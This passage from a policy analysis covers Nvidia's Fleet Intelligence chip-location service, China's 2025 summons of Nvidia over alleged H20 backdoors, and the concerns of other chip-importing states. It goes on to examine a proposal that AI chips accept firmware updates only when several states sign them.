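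Fleet Intelligence can read data but cannot control the chip. As Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* points out, Nvidia could not use it to switch off GPUs found in China, though it could probably use the data to work out how they got there. The operator can stop the agent, disconnect it from Nvidia with one command, or have it save data to a local file instead. Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so an operator can check what it sends. A future version could do more, but a careful operator could read the new code before installing it.

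### How it infers location

Nvidia has not explained exactly how the service locates a chip. The location may come from the operator. Servers belong to "compute zones", groups of machines in the same data centre, state or country. Nvidia's *Inventory* page says the operator's agent now supplies the zone's name, which users can no longer assign in Nvidia's own interface. A dishonest operator could therefore label a server in Shenzhen as being in Malaysia.

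Another source of location information is the time messages take to travel. *Nvidia is reportedly testing tracking software as chip smuggling rumors swirl* (Szkutak, 2025) cites a Reuters report that communication delays between servers gave a sense of where a chip was. The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*, also citing Reuters, says the software could identify the country without using GPS. In December 2026, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* likewise mentioned both server data and delay, while *Маячок в видеокарте?* (Antipov, 2026) noted that Nvidia had not disclosed the precise method.

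The service stores a location. Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release notes list one location field for the machine and another for its compute zone, but the field names do not make clear whether the values come from measured delays, an internet address or the operator's own label.

How well Nvidia can verify a GPU's location by timing depends on what it times. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU to Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and routes its messages through a relay computer in southern Malaysia. If a server in Singapore times the GPU's own signed reply to a random number, the trip to Shenzhen and back adds at least 26 milliseconds, so the GPU cannot appear to be in Malaysia. If the server times only its connection to the relay, the reply arrives within a few milliseconds and the GPU appears to be nearby.

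Locating chips by timing is also imprecise. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that such methods are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That would distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two neighbouring data centres.

### Foster's account of Nvidia's private view

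Until November 2026, Nvidia avoided saying in public whether Fleet Intelligence could help stop smuggling. It confirmed to Reuters in December 2025 that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not discuss its use against smugglers. When MIT Technology Review asked again in October 2026, Nvidia replied that governments and the media had found only "insignificant diversion", which it said was tiny compared with the computing power China already had.

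MIT Technology Review reported on 12 November that Nvidia's representatives had told Foster that chip tracking was feasible. The magazine noted that this went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster said he had not asked why the company did not adopt such tools voluntarily.

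Other evidence makes the account believable. Before the Chip Security Act was introduced in 2025, Foster, a former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the necessary technology. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed.

Foster's account is also consistent with Reber's post, because Reber objected to disabling chips, not to locating them. Foster's next proposal would conflict with the post. He plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs and a check before a chip could connect, as Newsroom America also reported. His 2025 plans included stopping unlicensed chips from starting up. A chip that can prove its identity and location already has part of what such a licence check needs.

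### The requirement for foreign cloud providers

By late November Nvidia was under heavy pressure in Washington. US authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, over the suspected smuggling of Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed says reports about its business lack verifiable evidence. BIS had just issued rules against Chinese companies using restricted chips through data centres outside China. Nvidia's chief executive was due to begin appearances before Congress the next day, according to ABC News' *Nvidia announces new measures on national security, export control compliance* (2026).

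Nvidia said in a 30 November release, *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs*, that it would require Fleet Intelligence "for non-US Neocloud providers" to help combat smuggling and diversion. A neocloud is a cloud company that specialises in renting out GPUs. The tool would let these companies verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and Nvidia would continue its own checks at customers' sites.

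Nvidia did not define "neocloud" or say whether "non-US" refers to a company's headquarters or its data centres. On the most natural reading, a Malaysian company that rents out GPUs in Johor would have to use the tool, but an American cloud company with a data centre there would not. Neither would a Malaysian bank or ministry that used GPUs only for its own work. It is unclear whether the requirement covers a state-owned company that rents computing power to local researchers.

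Voltgrid News noted that Nvidia also gave no start date, list of chip models or penalty for refusal. Antipov adds that Nvidia has not clarified when, or whether, the requirement will apply to GPUs it has already sold. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but outsiders cannot tell what share that is without a figure for all its GPUs in use.

Voltgrid News describes the tool as a condition of buying. Nvidia has not used those words, but it could obviously enforce such a condition through its control over supply. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that the company requires these lists before it allocates any GPUs, and can take chips back if the data centre they were meant for falls behind schedule. Nvidia declined to comment on that report. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia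 tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays another report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to become official Nvidia partners. While demand exceeds supply, a neocloud that refuses Nvidia's terms could lose its place to a competitor that accepts them.

### A rule change by contract

The requirement works through contracts, not firmware. A neocloud that refused could keep running its existing chips, because nothing in them would expire or check for the agent. But it would risk losing its next order, and perhaps its status as an Nvidia partner.

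For future purchases, this is a new term of sale, which a buyer can weigh against the alternatives. Refusing new orders until a customer enrolled the GPUs it already owned would be a more serious change, because it would impose a duty that did not exist when the customer bought those chips. Nvidia has not announced such a policy, but it has a reason to adopt one, since a rule for new chips alone would not cover the chips it has already sold.

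In either case, Nvidia can make the change without approval from importing states. It also moved quickly, announcing a requirement less than a year after it announced an opt-in service and only about six months after the service became generally available. By comparison, the Chip Security Act would give officials a full year after enactment for their first rule. Nvidia can also vary its terms by customer, which it cannot easily do with firmware that all owners share.

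The requirement makes it easier for Nvidia, and possibly the US government, to observe chips abroad. The agent sends its reports to a cloud service run by an American company. Nvidia says customers manage this data, but it has not said whether BIS could obtain the data outside an audit. An importing state that considers the location and use of its computing power sensitive should assume that a US court or agency could demand the records.

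### Reasons and criticism

Nvidia says its software tool is meant to combat smuggling and protect US national security. It offered no new evidence that smuggling had worsened, and only weeks earlier it had called diversion insignificant. Political pressure therefore probably explains the timing better than any discovery about smugglers. Nvidia may also hope the tool will persuade Congress not to demand stricter controls in the chips themselves.

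Some sellers think Fleet Intelligence could benefit their customers. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with a hub in Malaysia, said the new US remote-access rules were slowing down honest customers and could end up "vilifying an entire region", but he said he would gladly adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Supporters of the Chip Security Act also propose exchanging tracking for easier approval, but Nvidia cannot guarantee this because it has no power to grant export licences.

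People who want strict enforcement can object that the requirement will catch few smugglers. A smuggler could buy through a company that is not a neocloud and never install the agent. An enrolled operator could disconnect some servers and claim they were under repair. The requirement would still help investigators, because a company that enrolled 5,000 GPUs and later reported only 3,000 would have to account for the rest.

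The strongest criticism concerns consent. Reber had argued that acceptable software differs from a backdoor partly because it is optional and under the user's control. A neocloud that must install Fleet Intelligence to get chips, and has no comparable supplier, knows about the software but has little real choice. Nvidia can fairly reply that the tool cannot disable a chip and that operators can inspect it and switch it off. It has therefore kept its promise about kill switches. But the change shows importing states that a feature Nvidia calls optional can become compulsory within a year under pressure from Washington, without a new law. Nvidia's assurance that its chips will never have a kill switch is also a company policy, so a state that relies on it has no contract or treaty to enforce if the policy changes.

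## The objections of China and other importing states

Sixteen months before the Fleet Intelligence requirement, Chinese officials had asked for more than Nvidia's assurances in a dispute over the H20, a chip Nvidia designed in late 2023 to stay within US export limits. 德正 (2025), reporting for Deutsche Welle, put the H20's performance at 15% to 30% of the H100's and its share of Nvidia's revenue in China at 80%.

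### The summons of 31 July 2025

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain "security risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors" in its H20 chip and to submit supporting documents, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). The CAC wrote that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, that US lawmakers wanted tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies as mature. It did not name the experts or describe any test of an H20.

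Reports differed on how strong a claim the announcement made. Xinhua's English-language report, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said only that the chips were "alleged" to pose serious risks. Caixin Global's *CX Briefing* (2025) reported that the CAC had asserted a backdoor vulnerability in the H20. The CAC offered support only for the claim that Nvidia could build a remote shutdown, which is much weaker than the claim that the H20 contains one.

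The CAC named the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as its authority for summoning Nvidia. Geopolitechs quotes an article in each that lets officials summon a company after they discover a significant security risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and the fines that could follow are at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), which is tiny for a company of Nvidia's size.

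A formal cybersecurity review would have threatened Nvidia much more. The CAC opened one on the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and failed the company on 21 May. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them. The CAC did not announce such a review of Nvidia, but Nvidia knew what had happened to Micron.

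China summoned Nvidia about two weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales to China again. The Trump administration had blocked the sales in April 2025 and reversed itself in mid-July, and Nvidia then expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, according to *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign chips might contain backdoors and suggested that people in sensitive posts use Chinese ones. Two days later, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features" on advanced chips. American and Chinese negotiators then met for trade talks in Stockholm, days before the summons.

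### From purchase guidance to the end of H200 sales

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. On 1 August a commentary under the name of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*). It was titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" David Bandurski of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, points out that the commentary never appeared in print. A young editor had posted it on the paper's WeChat account, with a video version, in a chatty style that the paper does not use to state the leadership's view. Bandurski reads it as an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable, though many foreign outlets treated it as the voice of the newspaper.

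Over several weeks, officials were meanwhile privately sending companies notices that discouraged them from buying or using the H20, warning most strongly against its use in government and national-security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The CAC told ByteDance and Alibaba, two of China's largest internet companies, to halt new orders on security grounds, according to Notebookcheck. On 22 August, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that China had asked about backdoors and that Nvidia had clearly told it the H20 had none.

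The restrictions soon spread beyond the H20. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. In November Reuters reported guidance that data centres with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but Beijing was slow to allow imports, and by May 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from the H200 there. In July Chinese officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and the AI company DeepSeek that they could buy limited numbers if they stated how many they needed and why. The total might stay below 200,000, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). A single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of the newer Blackwell processors.

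By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s (Moon, *China reportedly allows ByteDance and Tencent to import 10,000 H200 chips*, 2026). According to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026), Washington's licences allowed each company up to 100,000, but most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that H200 sales to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, which was $89 billion that quarter (ifeng, *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%*, 2026).

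Nvidia's sales of licensed Hopper-generation chips to China then rose sharply, to $2.4 billion in the following quarter, according to Betz (2026), in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. On 17 November 2026 Kress announced that Nvidia would ship no more of them to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia still had US approval to sell, so a withdrawn export licence does not explain the decision. Chinese import limits or political pressure in Washington might explain it, but nothing public connects the decision to a security finding.

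### The lack of evidence for a backdoor

By December 2026 the CAC had published no technical evidence of a backdoor in the H20, such as test results, suspicious code or circuit diagrams, and no conclusions from the documents it had demanded. According to Fudzilla, Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, was sceptical from the start because the CAC's wording was vague and it offered no evidence.

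Chinese state media explained how a backdoor could work. The most detailed explanation was *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It describes a hidden circuit in the chip's power-management module that could cut the power after, for example, 500 hours of use. It also describes altered start-up firmware that could check the chip's location or authorisation and stop it from running if the check fails. A third route is through driver updates, which developers must install to use the newest features of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform.

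Chinese companies had been running H20s since late 2023, so the 500-hour timer in the example, which would run out in about three weeks, would have gone off long before the summons. The companies could not rule out a timer set for several years or a circuit triggered by a signal.

The article's best technical point is that firmware written only for the H20 could disable Chinese data centres and hardly anyone else's, because Nvidia sold that chip almost exclusively to China. Firmware shared by all Nvidia's customers is poorly suited to targeting one country. A chip that Nvidia designs to satisfy export controls on one country is therefore the easiest to disable there. The H200 carries less of this risk because customers elsewhere use it too, though firmware that treated individual chips differently could still target those in China.

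The article relies on Representative Foster and a report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, for its claim that the technology is mature. The report proposed using features in AI chips to enforce US policy, and noted that many of the necessary functions were already widespread in chips from Nvidia and others. Such functions, which include secure boot and remote attestation, would make an operating licence easier to build but do not amount to one.

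Ma Jun and Wu Yan (2025) give the better argument for suspicion in the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper. They quote Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, who observed that Nvidia keeps secret most of the H20's design and the source code of its key drivers and firmware. Outsiders therefore cannot quickly confirm Nvidia's denial by taking the chip apart. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, added that drivers are too complex and change too often for anyone to fully inspect every release.

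One of Ma and Wu's historical examples is weaker than it looks. In 2017, researchers at a Russian security company found an undocumented setting that switches off most of the Management Engine, a small processor inside Intel's chips. Ma and Wu present it as a possible backdoor for the US National Security Agency. Intel explained at the time that it had added the setting for a US government programme for high-security computers. The setting lets owners disable a component they distrust, which is roughly the opposite of a backdoor. But Intel had built a feature for its home government without telling its other customers, and a Chinese buyer could reasonably worry about that.

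### How a proposed law changes the risk

China's objection would hold even if the H20 contained nothing unusual. A buyer of AI chips expects to use them for about five years and to install new drivers and firmware throughout. It therefore has to judge what updates Nvidia will sign in the future, which it cannot learn by inspecting the chip today. If members of the US Congress propose that exported chips should report their location, and one sponsor also wants to prevent unlicensed chips from starting, the buyer learns more about what those updates might contain.

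If Chinese planners put the chance that Washington will order Nvidia to disable chips in China at 2% a year, the risk over five years is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 10%. If the debate in Congress leads them to double the annual figure, the five-year risk rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, but they show why Nvidia's denial could not remove China's concern. The risk would have risen even if Nvidia was telling the truth about every chip it had sold.

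The likely timing makes the loss worse. Washington would have most reason to disable AI chips in China during a military crisis, perhaps over Taiwan, when China would most need them and could not buy replacements. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) reports, citing people close to the CAC, that officials were worried about a future threat to disable the chips remotely and wanted to warn Nvidia and other American chipmakers. On this account, the CAC summoned Nvidia in response to American policy and demanded documents about the H20 partly to deliver that warning.

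The argument has limits, because operators can decline a voluntary update and later drafts of the US bill do not direct officials to require kill switches. Washington would also learn little from a location check on lawfully sold H20s, which are supposed to be in China, though it might learn which sites hold them.

The argument also applies to much more than AI chips, including Intel processors and Microsoft Windows. American companies update these products too, and the US government could compel those companies in the same way. China has been replacing such products in government offices for years, so its position on government use is fairly consistent. But its commercial companies still use them widely, which suggests that Beijing tolerates the risk where the alternatives are poor and the use is not sensitive.

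### Security, bargaining and domestic chips

Many observers suspected that China summoned Nvidia mainly for reasons other than security. Chen, an adviser at the Asia Group consultancy, saw the summons chiefly as a political signal to a domestic audience. China had allowed H20 sales since 2023 and did not stop them when it summoned Nvidia. By raising doubts just after the US reversal, it presented itself as a buyer that could refuse the chips. China was also investigating Nvidia under its antitrust law, Deutsche Welle reported, so the summons added to existing pressure on the company.

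Analysts disagreed about how much leverage China had. According to Notebookcheck, Tilly Zhang of the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics thought that better Chinese chips had allowed Beijing to use access for Nvidia's chips as leverage in negotiations. Charlie Chai of 86Research expected mostly symbolic pressure, since most Chinese developers had built their work on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Nvidia evidently expected demand to hold, as it had just ordered about 300,000 more H20s from its manufacturer, TSMC.

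The other suspected motive was to help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei and Cambricon. On 15 July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that Washington wanted to sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". Senior Chinese leaders found this insulting, and Tom's Hardware's *China tells tech giants to halt Nvidia H20 orders* connects their reaction to memories of the Opium Wars. The CAC then worked with the economic planning commission and the industry ministry to promote local chips, according to Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*, which relayed a Financial Times report. Fudzilla reported that, according to a source close to the regulators, Lutnick had given them "one more reason" to push local chips.

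The order of events supports this account. If Notebookcheck's dates are right, the CAC told companies to stop ordering H20s within a week of Lutnick's remarks, before the AI Action Plan appeared and more than a week before the CAC asked Nvidia for an explanation. A regulator that mainly wanted to learn whether the chip was safe would more likely have questioned Nvidia first. Yuyuan Tantian also gave reasons to buy another chip that have nothing to do with backdoors. It wrote that the H20 is slow and wastes electricity, delivering about 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt against a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5.

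Some of the evidence fits a real security concern better than a purely commercial motive. The Ministry of State Security issued its warning ten days before the summons. The guidance that Bloomberg described was strictest for government and security work, where a shutdown or leak would do the most harm. A policy meant only to win customers for Huawei would have had little reason to be stricter about government work than about commercial uses such as video apps.

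China's actions in 2026 reveal more about its priorities than its statements in 2025. The American threat had grown by July 2026, because the Chip Security Act had cleared a House committee. Beijing should have become stricter if fear of future updates had governed its policy on commercial purchases, but it let companies buy H200s because they were short of computing power. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) said the aim was to ease a training bottleneck temporarily while China kept working towards self-sufficiency. For commercial users, the supply of Chinese chips seems to have mattered more than the risk of a backdoor.

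Even a Chinese university with deep ties to the armed forces bought H200s in October 2026, according to procurement records described in *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The university may have planned to keep the chips on an isolated network and never update them, which would remove much of the danger, or it may have ignored the official warnings.

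Security and industrial policy are hard to separate because both favour buying domestic chips. A state that fears an American shutdown can protect itself best by building its own chips, and Chinese chipmakers benefit when officials share that fear. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, an analysis of the H20 decision, noted that Washington's hope of keeping China dependent on American technology clashed with Beijing's drive for self-reliance. Better assurances about firmware would therefore remove only part of China's reason to avoid Nvidia. They might matter to companies that want the chips anyway, but China would probably go on subsidising Huawei even if it could verify every update.

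### Gulf states, Southeast Asia, India and Europe

Other importing states have worried more about whether they can buy chips than about backdoors. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published a rule that would have limited exports of advanced AI chips to most countries, including India, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia and 17 of the EU's 27 members. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. The rule would not have affected chips already installed, but it showed governments that the United States could cap the growth of their AI industries without changing any chip's firmware.

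Importing states may fear losing access to chips, a shutdown of chips they already own, or surveillance, in which a foreign government learns where the chips are or what they do. These fears are separate, and several countries have accepted surveillance to gain access.

The Gulf states made the clearest bargain of this kind. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates agreed with Washington on a very large AI campus in Abu Dhabi and promised to keep American technology from being diverted. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements. Both governments thus accepted close American observation in exchange for the chips. They may still fear a shutdown, but they would not have received the chips if they had refused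 the conditions.

Malaysia has also helped to enforce American rules. Since July 2025 its trade ministry has required a permit for anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of US origin. Two months earlier a deputy minister announced a national AI project using Huawei chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks almost at once. The episode suggests that Malaysia saw some value in a second supplier but did not want to risk its access to American chips. Its data centres serve many foreign customers, who could go elsewhere if Washington came to regard the country as a smuggling route.

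India has tried to secure access to AI chips while reducing its dependence on foreign ones. By late 2025, the government's IndiaAI Mission had arranged subsidised use of more than 38,000 GPUs, most of them foreign, while ministers promised an Indian-designed GPU within a few years. *NVIDIA's H20 Chips and China* (Nelika, 2025), a paper for an Indian defence think tank, treated the H20 dispute as an example of how hard it is to manage trust in technology, though this is one analyst's view and not government policy.

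India has acted more firmly on surveillance, though its rule covers cameras rather than chips. Since April 2025, makers of internet-connected security cameras have had to submit their hardware, software and source code to government-approved laboratories before selling in India. Officials were concerned mainly about Chinese manufacturers. If India applied the same rule to AI chips, Nvidia would have to disclose firmware that it now keeps closed. But India has more bargaining power over camera makers than over Nvidia, because it has many camera makers to choose from.

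European governments have voiced all three concerns. When the Biden rule appeared, two European commissioners objected that it restricted some member states' access to chips and argued that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and planned to align its technology-security requirements with American ones. Like the Gulf states, it offered to cooperate on preventing diversion in return for a supply of chips.

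Europe's concern about surveillance comes mainly from cloud computing. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, lets American authorities demand data from American providers even when it is stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that the company could not guarantee that French data would never reach US authorities without French consent. Nvidia's new tracking requirement raises a similar issue for European companies that rent out GPUs, such as Nscale in Britain and Nebius in the Netherlands, though it covers their machines rather than their customers' files.

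In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for scoring the sovereignty of cloud services that EU institutions buy. Bidders lose marks if they depend heavily on suppliers outside the EU, and the criteria include the origin of firmware, the code embedded in hardware. This response is milder than China's, since a bidder with Nvidia chips can still win if it scores well on other criteria.

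Europe also has few alternatives. Its €30 billion plan for AI "gigafactories", which are very large public-private data centres, was still mostly unfunded in August 2026, according to *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026). European ownership of such a data centre would make it harder for American authorities to obtain the data stored there, but would not change who signs the chips' firmware.

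## The case for shared control: updates signed by several states

Importing states have different complaints about American chips, but many stem from Nvidia's sole power to sign firmware, which US law can compel it to use. Aarne and Petrie propose dividing that power by building chips that accept new rules only after several states or blocs of states have signed them. They call each of these signers an approver.

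The proposal is part of the flexHEG design, so it needs hardware that no vendor sells yet. The manufacturer would load the approvers' public keys into each guarantee processor during assembly. Adding a multiple-signature requirement to the firmware of today's Nvidia chips would not achieve the same result, because Nvidia could remove the requirement by signing a version without it.

### How a chip would count signatures

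Petrie and Aarne set out the check in short pseudocode, a simplified outline of a program. The chip stores a list of n authorised signers, their public keys, and the number k of signers who must sign. An update arrives as a firmware file with a set of signatures, each labelled with the signer's name.

The chip first computes the update file's hash, then checks the signatures one at a time. It ignores a signature if the signer is not on its list or has already been counted, so no state is counted twice. Otherwise it tests the signature against the hash and the signer's public key, and adds one to the count if the signature is valid. The chip accepts the update as soon as the count reaches k, the required number of valid signatures, and rejects it if the signatures run out first.

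Suppose an update needs valid signatures from four different signers on the list (k = 4). A file arrives with valid signatures from the United States, the European Union and India, plus a second one from India, one from a company that is not on the list, and a corrupted one from China. The chip counts only the first three signatures, so it rejects the file.

Requiring several signatures needs no new cryptography, because chips already check one signature and would only have to repeat that check. *Governable AI* (2025) describes a similar scheme for people instead of states. Each signer uses a USB device holding a private key to sign the hash of the new rules, and the rules take effect if any M of N authorised people sign.

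The pseudocode does not check version numbers, so on its own it would accept an old, flawed file that k states had once signed. Petrie and Aarne list rollback protection among the features of the guarantee processor, so a complete design would reject such a file. The pseudocode also sets no expiry date for signatures. If three states signed a draft in March and a fourth signed it two years later, the file would become valid then, even if one of the first three no longer supported it. A signing deadline inside the file would prevent this.

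Secret signing is harder to rule out. A state can prove that it signed a file by showing the signature, but Petrie and Aarne think that proving it did not sign one would probably require hardware evidence from every device that holds the state's private key.

The check also does not cover what the file does. A file installed on every chip might still contain a list of serial numbers that must run at a tenth of their normal speed, or an instruction to stop any chip that cannot confirm its location. Even a rule that names no particular chip or country can be one-sided. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests firmware that would allow training only on models approved by an international authority. If that authority approved mostly American models, Chinese developers would bear most of the burden, even though the same rule applied to every chip. Approvers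 would therefore have to understand a file before signing it.

Updates can also change who signs future updates. Four of five approvers could remove the fifth from the list and then lower k, the number of signatures required. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a supermajority for a whole-system update and a smaller majority for changing a number within a fixed range. Requiring unanimity to change the list would protect the fifth state only if whole-system updates also required it, because those updates can rewrite the code that counts signatures.

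### The arithmetic of approval and refusal

If r of the n approvers refuse to sign, n − r signatures remain. The change still passes as long as n − r is at least k. To block it, the number of refusals must therefore reach

r = n − k + 1

If a change needs approval from k of n states, blocking it takes n − k + 1 refusals, so a single state can block a change only when k equals n. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. With five approvers and k = 4, their formula gives one, but the other four states could still pass the change.

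| Signatures required | Refusals that block a change | Can the home state change the rules alone? | Can the others overrule one state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 (in effect, today) | 1 | Yes | No other signers |
| 1 of 5 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | No | Yes |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | No | Yes |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | No | No |

Today, Nvidia alone signs updates to its chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for a worldwide "pause button" on AI development, would have a central authority license computing, which would still leave control with a single holder. An importing state would no longer depend on Washington, but it would depend on whoever controlled the authority. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, treats the key that signs licences as the seat of authority, and allows a group of representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent to hold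 it.

Suppose the five approvers are the United States, China, the European Union, India and a bloc of smaller importing states, and an update needs four signatures (k = 4). If the United States wanted every chip to check its location, it would need three of the others to agree, and any two could block it. With the support of the European Union, India and the smaller states, it could impose the rule on China. Those three could also join China to impose a limit on very large training runs, which would fall mainly on American companies.

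States need not have equal votes. Suppose the United States and China had three votes each, the European Union two, and India and the bloc one each. If a change needed eight of the ten votes, any three could block it, so the United States and China would each have a veto, and the European Union would need one ally to block a change. Aarne and Petrie think some large multinational companies might also have enough leverage to get a vote.

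Requiring several states to sign updates limits the power to impose new rules much more than the power to withhold firmware. Five states can sign only firmware that somebody has written, and the vendor writes the firmware for a proprietary chip. Washington could still forbid Nvidia to write or supply a fix. The flexHEG designers want open-source firmware, which would let engineers in other countries write one.

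The threshold should be low for operating licences. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep a chip running, so the chip would stop only if all of them refused. An importing state would therefore want a high threshold for new restrictions and a low one for permission to run. The low threshold would weaken the home state's enforcement, because one friendly state could keep licensing a smuggled chip.

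### Why major states would want vetoes

Aarne and Petrie make unanimity their basic configuration because they expect major states to insist on it. Without a veto, a state risks the others colluding to slow down a type of chip or AI model that it mainly uses. They might do this over a political quarrel or to make a leading AI developer share its technology. No technical test can guarantee that a rule is neutral, so a powerful state would bargain for enough votes to protect itself.

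They also argue that states might accept less because a supermajority that can overrule one member can stop that member from gaining too much power through AI. A government might agree to that if it didn't know whether it would end up as the dominant state or as one of its neighbours, but the United States and China have a fair idea of which states are ahead.

Giving every signer a veto slows decisions down. Suppose each of five signers has a 90% chance of approving an urgent update within a week, independently of the others. The chance that all five sign in time is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The chance that at least four sign in time is about 92%, slightly better than the 90% for a single signer. These figures are invented, and real governments would often delay for the same reason rather than independently, but most of the delay comes from waiting for the last signature.

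Unanimity also lets the most risk-tolerant approver block any restriction until that state thinks the danger justifies it. Suppose five states agree on the yearly risk of disaster, but would accept a limit on training only once that risk reached 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% respectively. A five-of-five rule would block the limit until the risk reached 20%, while a four-of-five rule could pass it at 10%. Adding approvers usually makes this worse, since a larger group is more likely to include a state that tolerates even more risk. This is a serious flaw for people who want AI safety rules, but an importing state that mainly fears new restrictions on its chips would welcome it.

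Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller importers act together as a collective approver instead of each having a veto, but do not say how the group would decide. If ten states shared one signature and six votes were needed to sign, Malaysia could block a change only with the support of four others. If all ten had to agree, any one of them could block a change for the whole world, which the major powers would be unlikely to accept.

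The bloc would also be open to pressure. Washington could offer six members larger chip shipments in return for the bloc's signature. A bloc would probably protect its members better against a rule that hurt all of them than against one aimed at a single unpopular member.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, suggests a more modest role for regional organisations such as the African Union, ASEAN (the Association of Southeast Asian Nations) and Mercosur, the South American trade bloc. Authorities under these organisations would check whether chips comply, settle disputes and adapt standards to local conditions. These authorities could also hold their bloc's signing key, though Gomes does not propose this.

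### Requiring the vendor's and the importing state's signatures

A narrower arrangement would need only two signatures, one from the vendor and one from the state where the chip operates. Petrie and Aarne do not propose this, but their algorithm allows it when k and n are both 2. A chip sold to a Malaysian data centre would carry the public keys of Nvidia and a Malaysian agency, and would reject any update unless both had signed it.

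A veto for the importing state would address its fear of unwanted rules more directly than a seat in a five-member group. Malaysia could refuse a restriction without finding allies, and no third country could vote on its chips. Nvidia would also keep a veto, so Malaysia could not remove security features or install firmware without Nvidia's approval. The two sides could set this up through a sales contract or a bilateral deal, without waiting for a treaty among rivals.

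The vendor could still send the same file to all customers, and each government would add its own signature. But chips in a country that was slow to sign would stay vulnerable for longer, and a small ministry might not have the engineers to review a large release. Some governments would probably sign whatever arrived, so their veto would offer little protection. Others might use the veto against their own data centres by refusing every update that did not suit the government.

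Resale complicates the scheme. If a Malaysian company sold its servers to a buyer in the Emirates, the chips would need a new key, and the update replacing the old one would need signatures from Nvidia and Malaysia. Smuggled chips would keep their old key. Washington might want Nvidia to issue firmware that disabled them, but Malaysia would have to sign it, and the smuggler could still refuse to install it.

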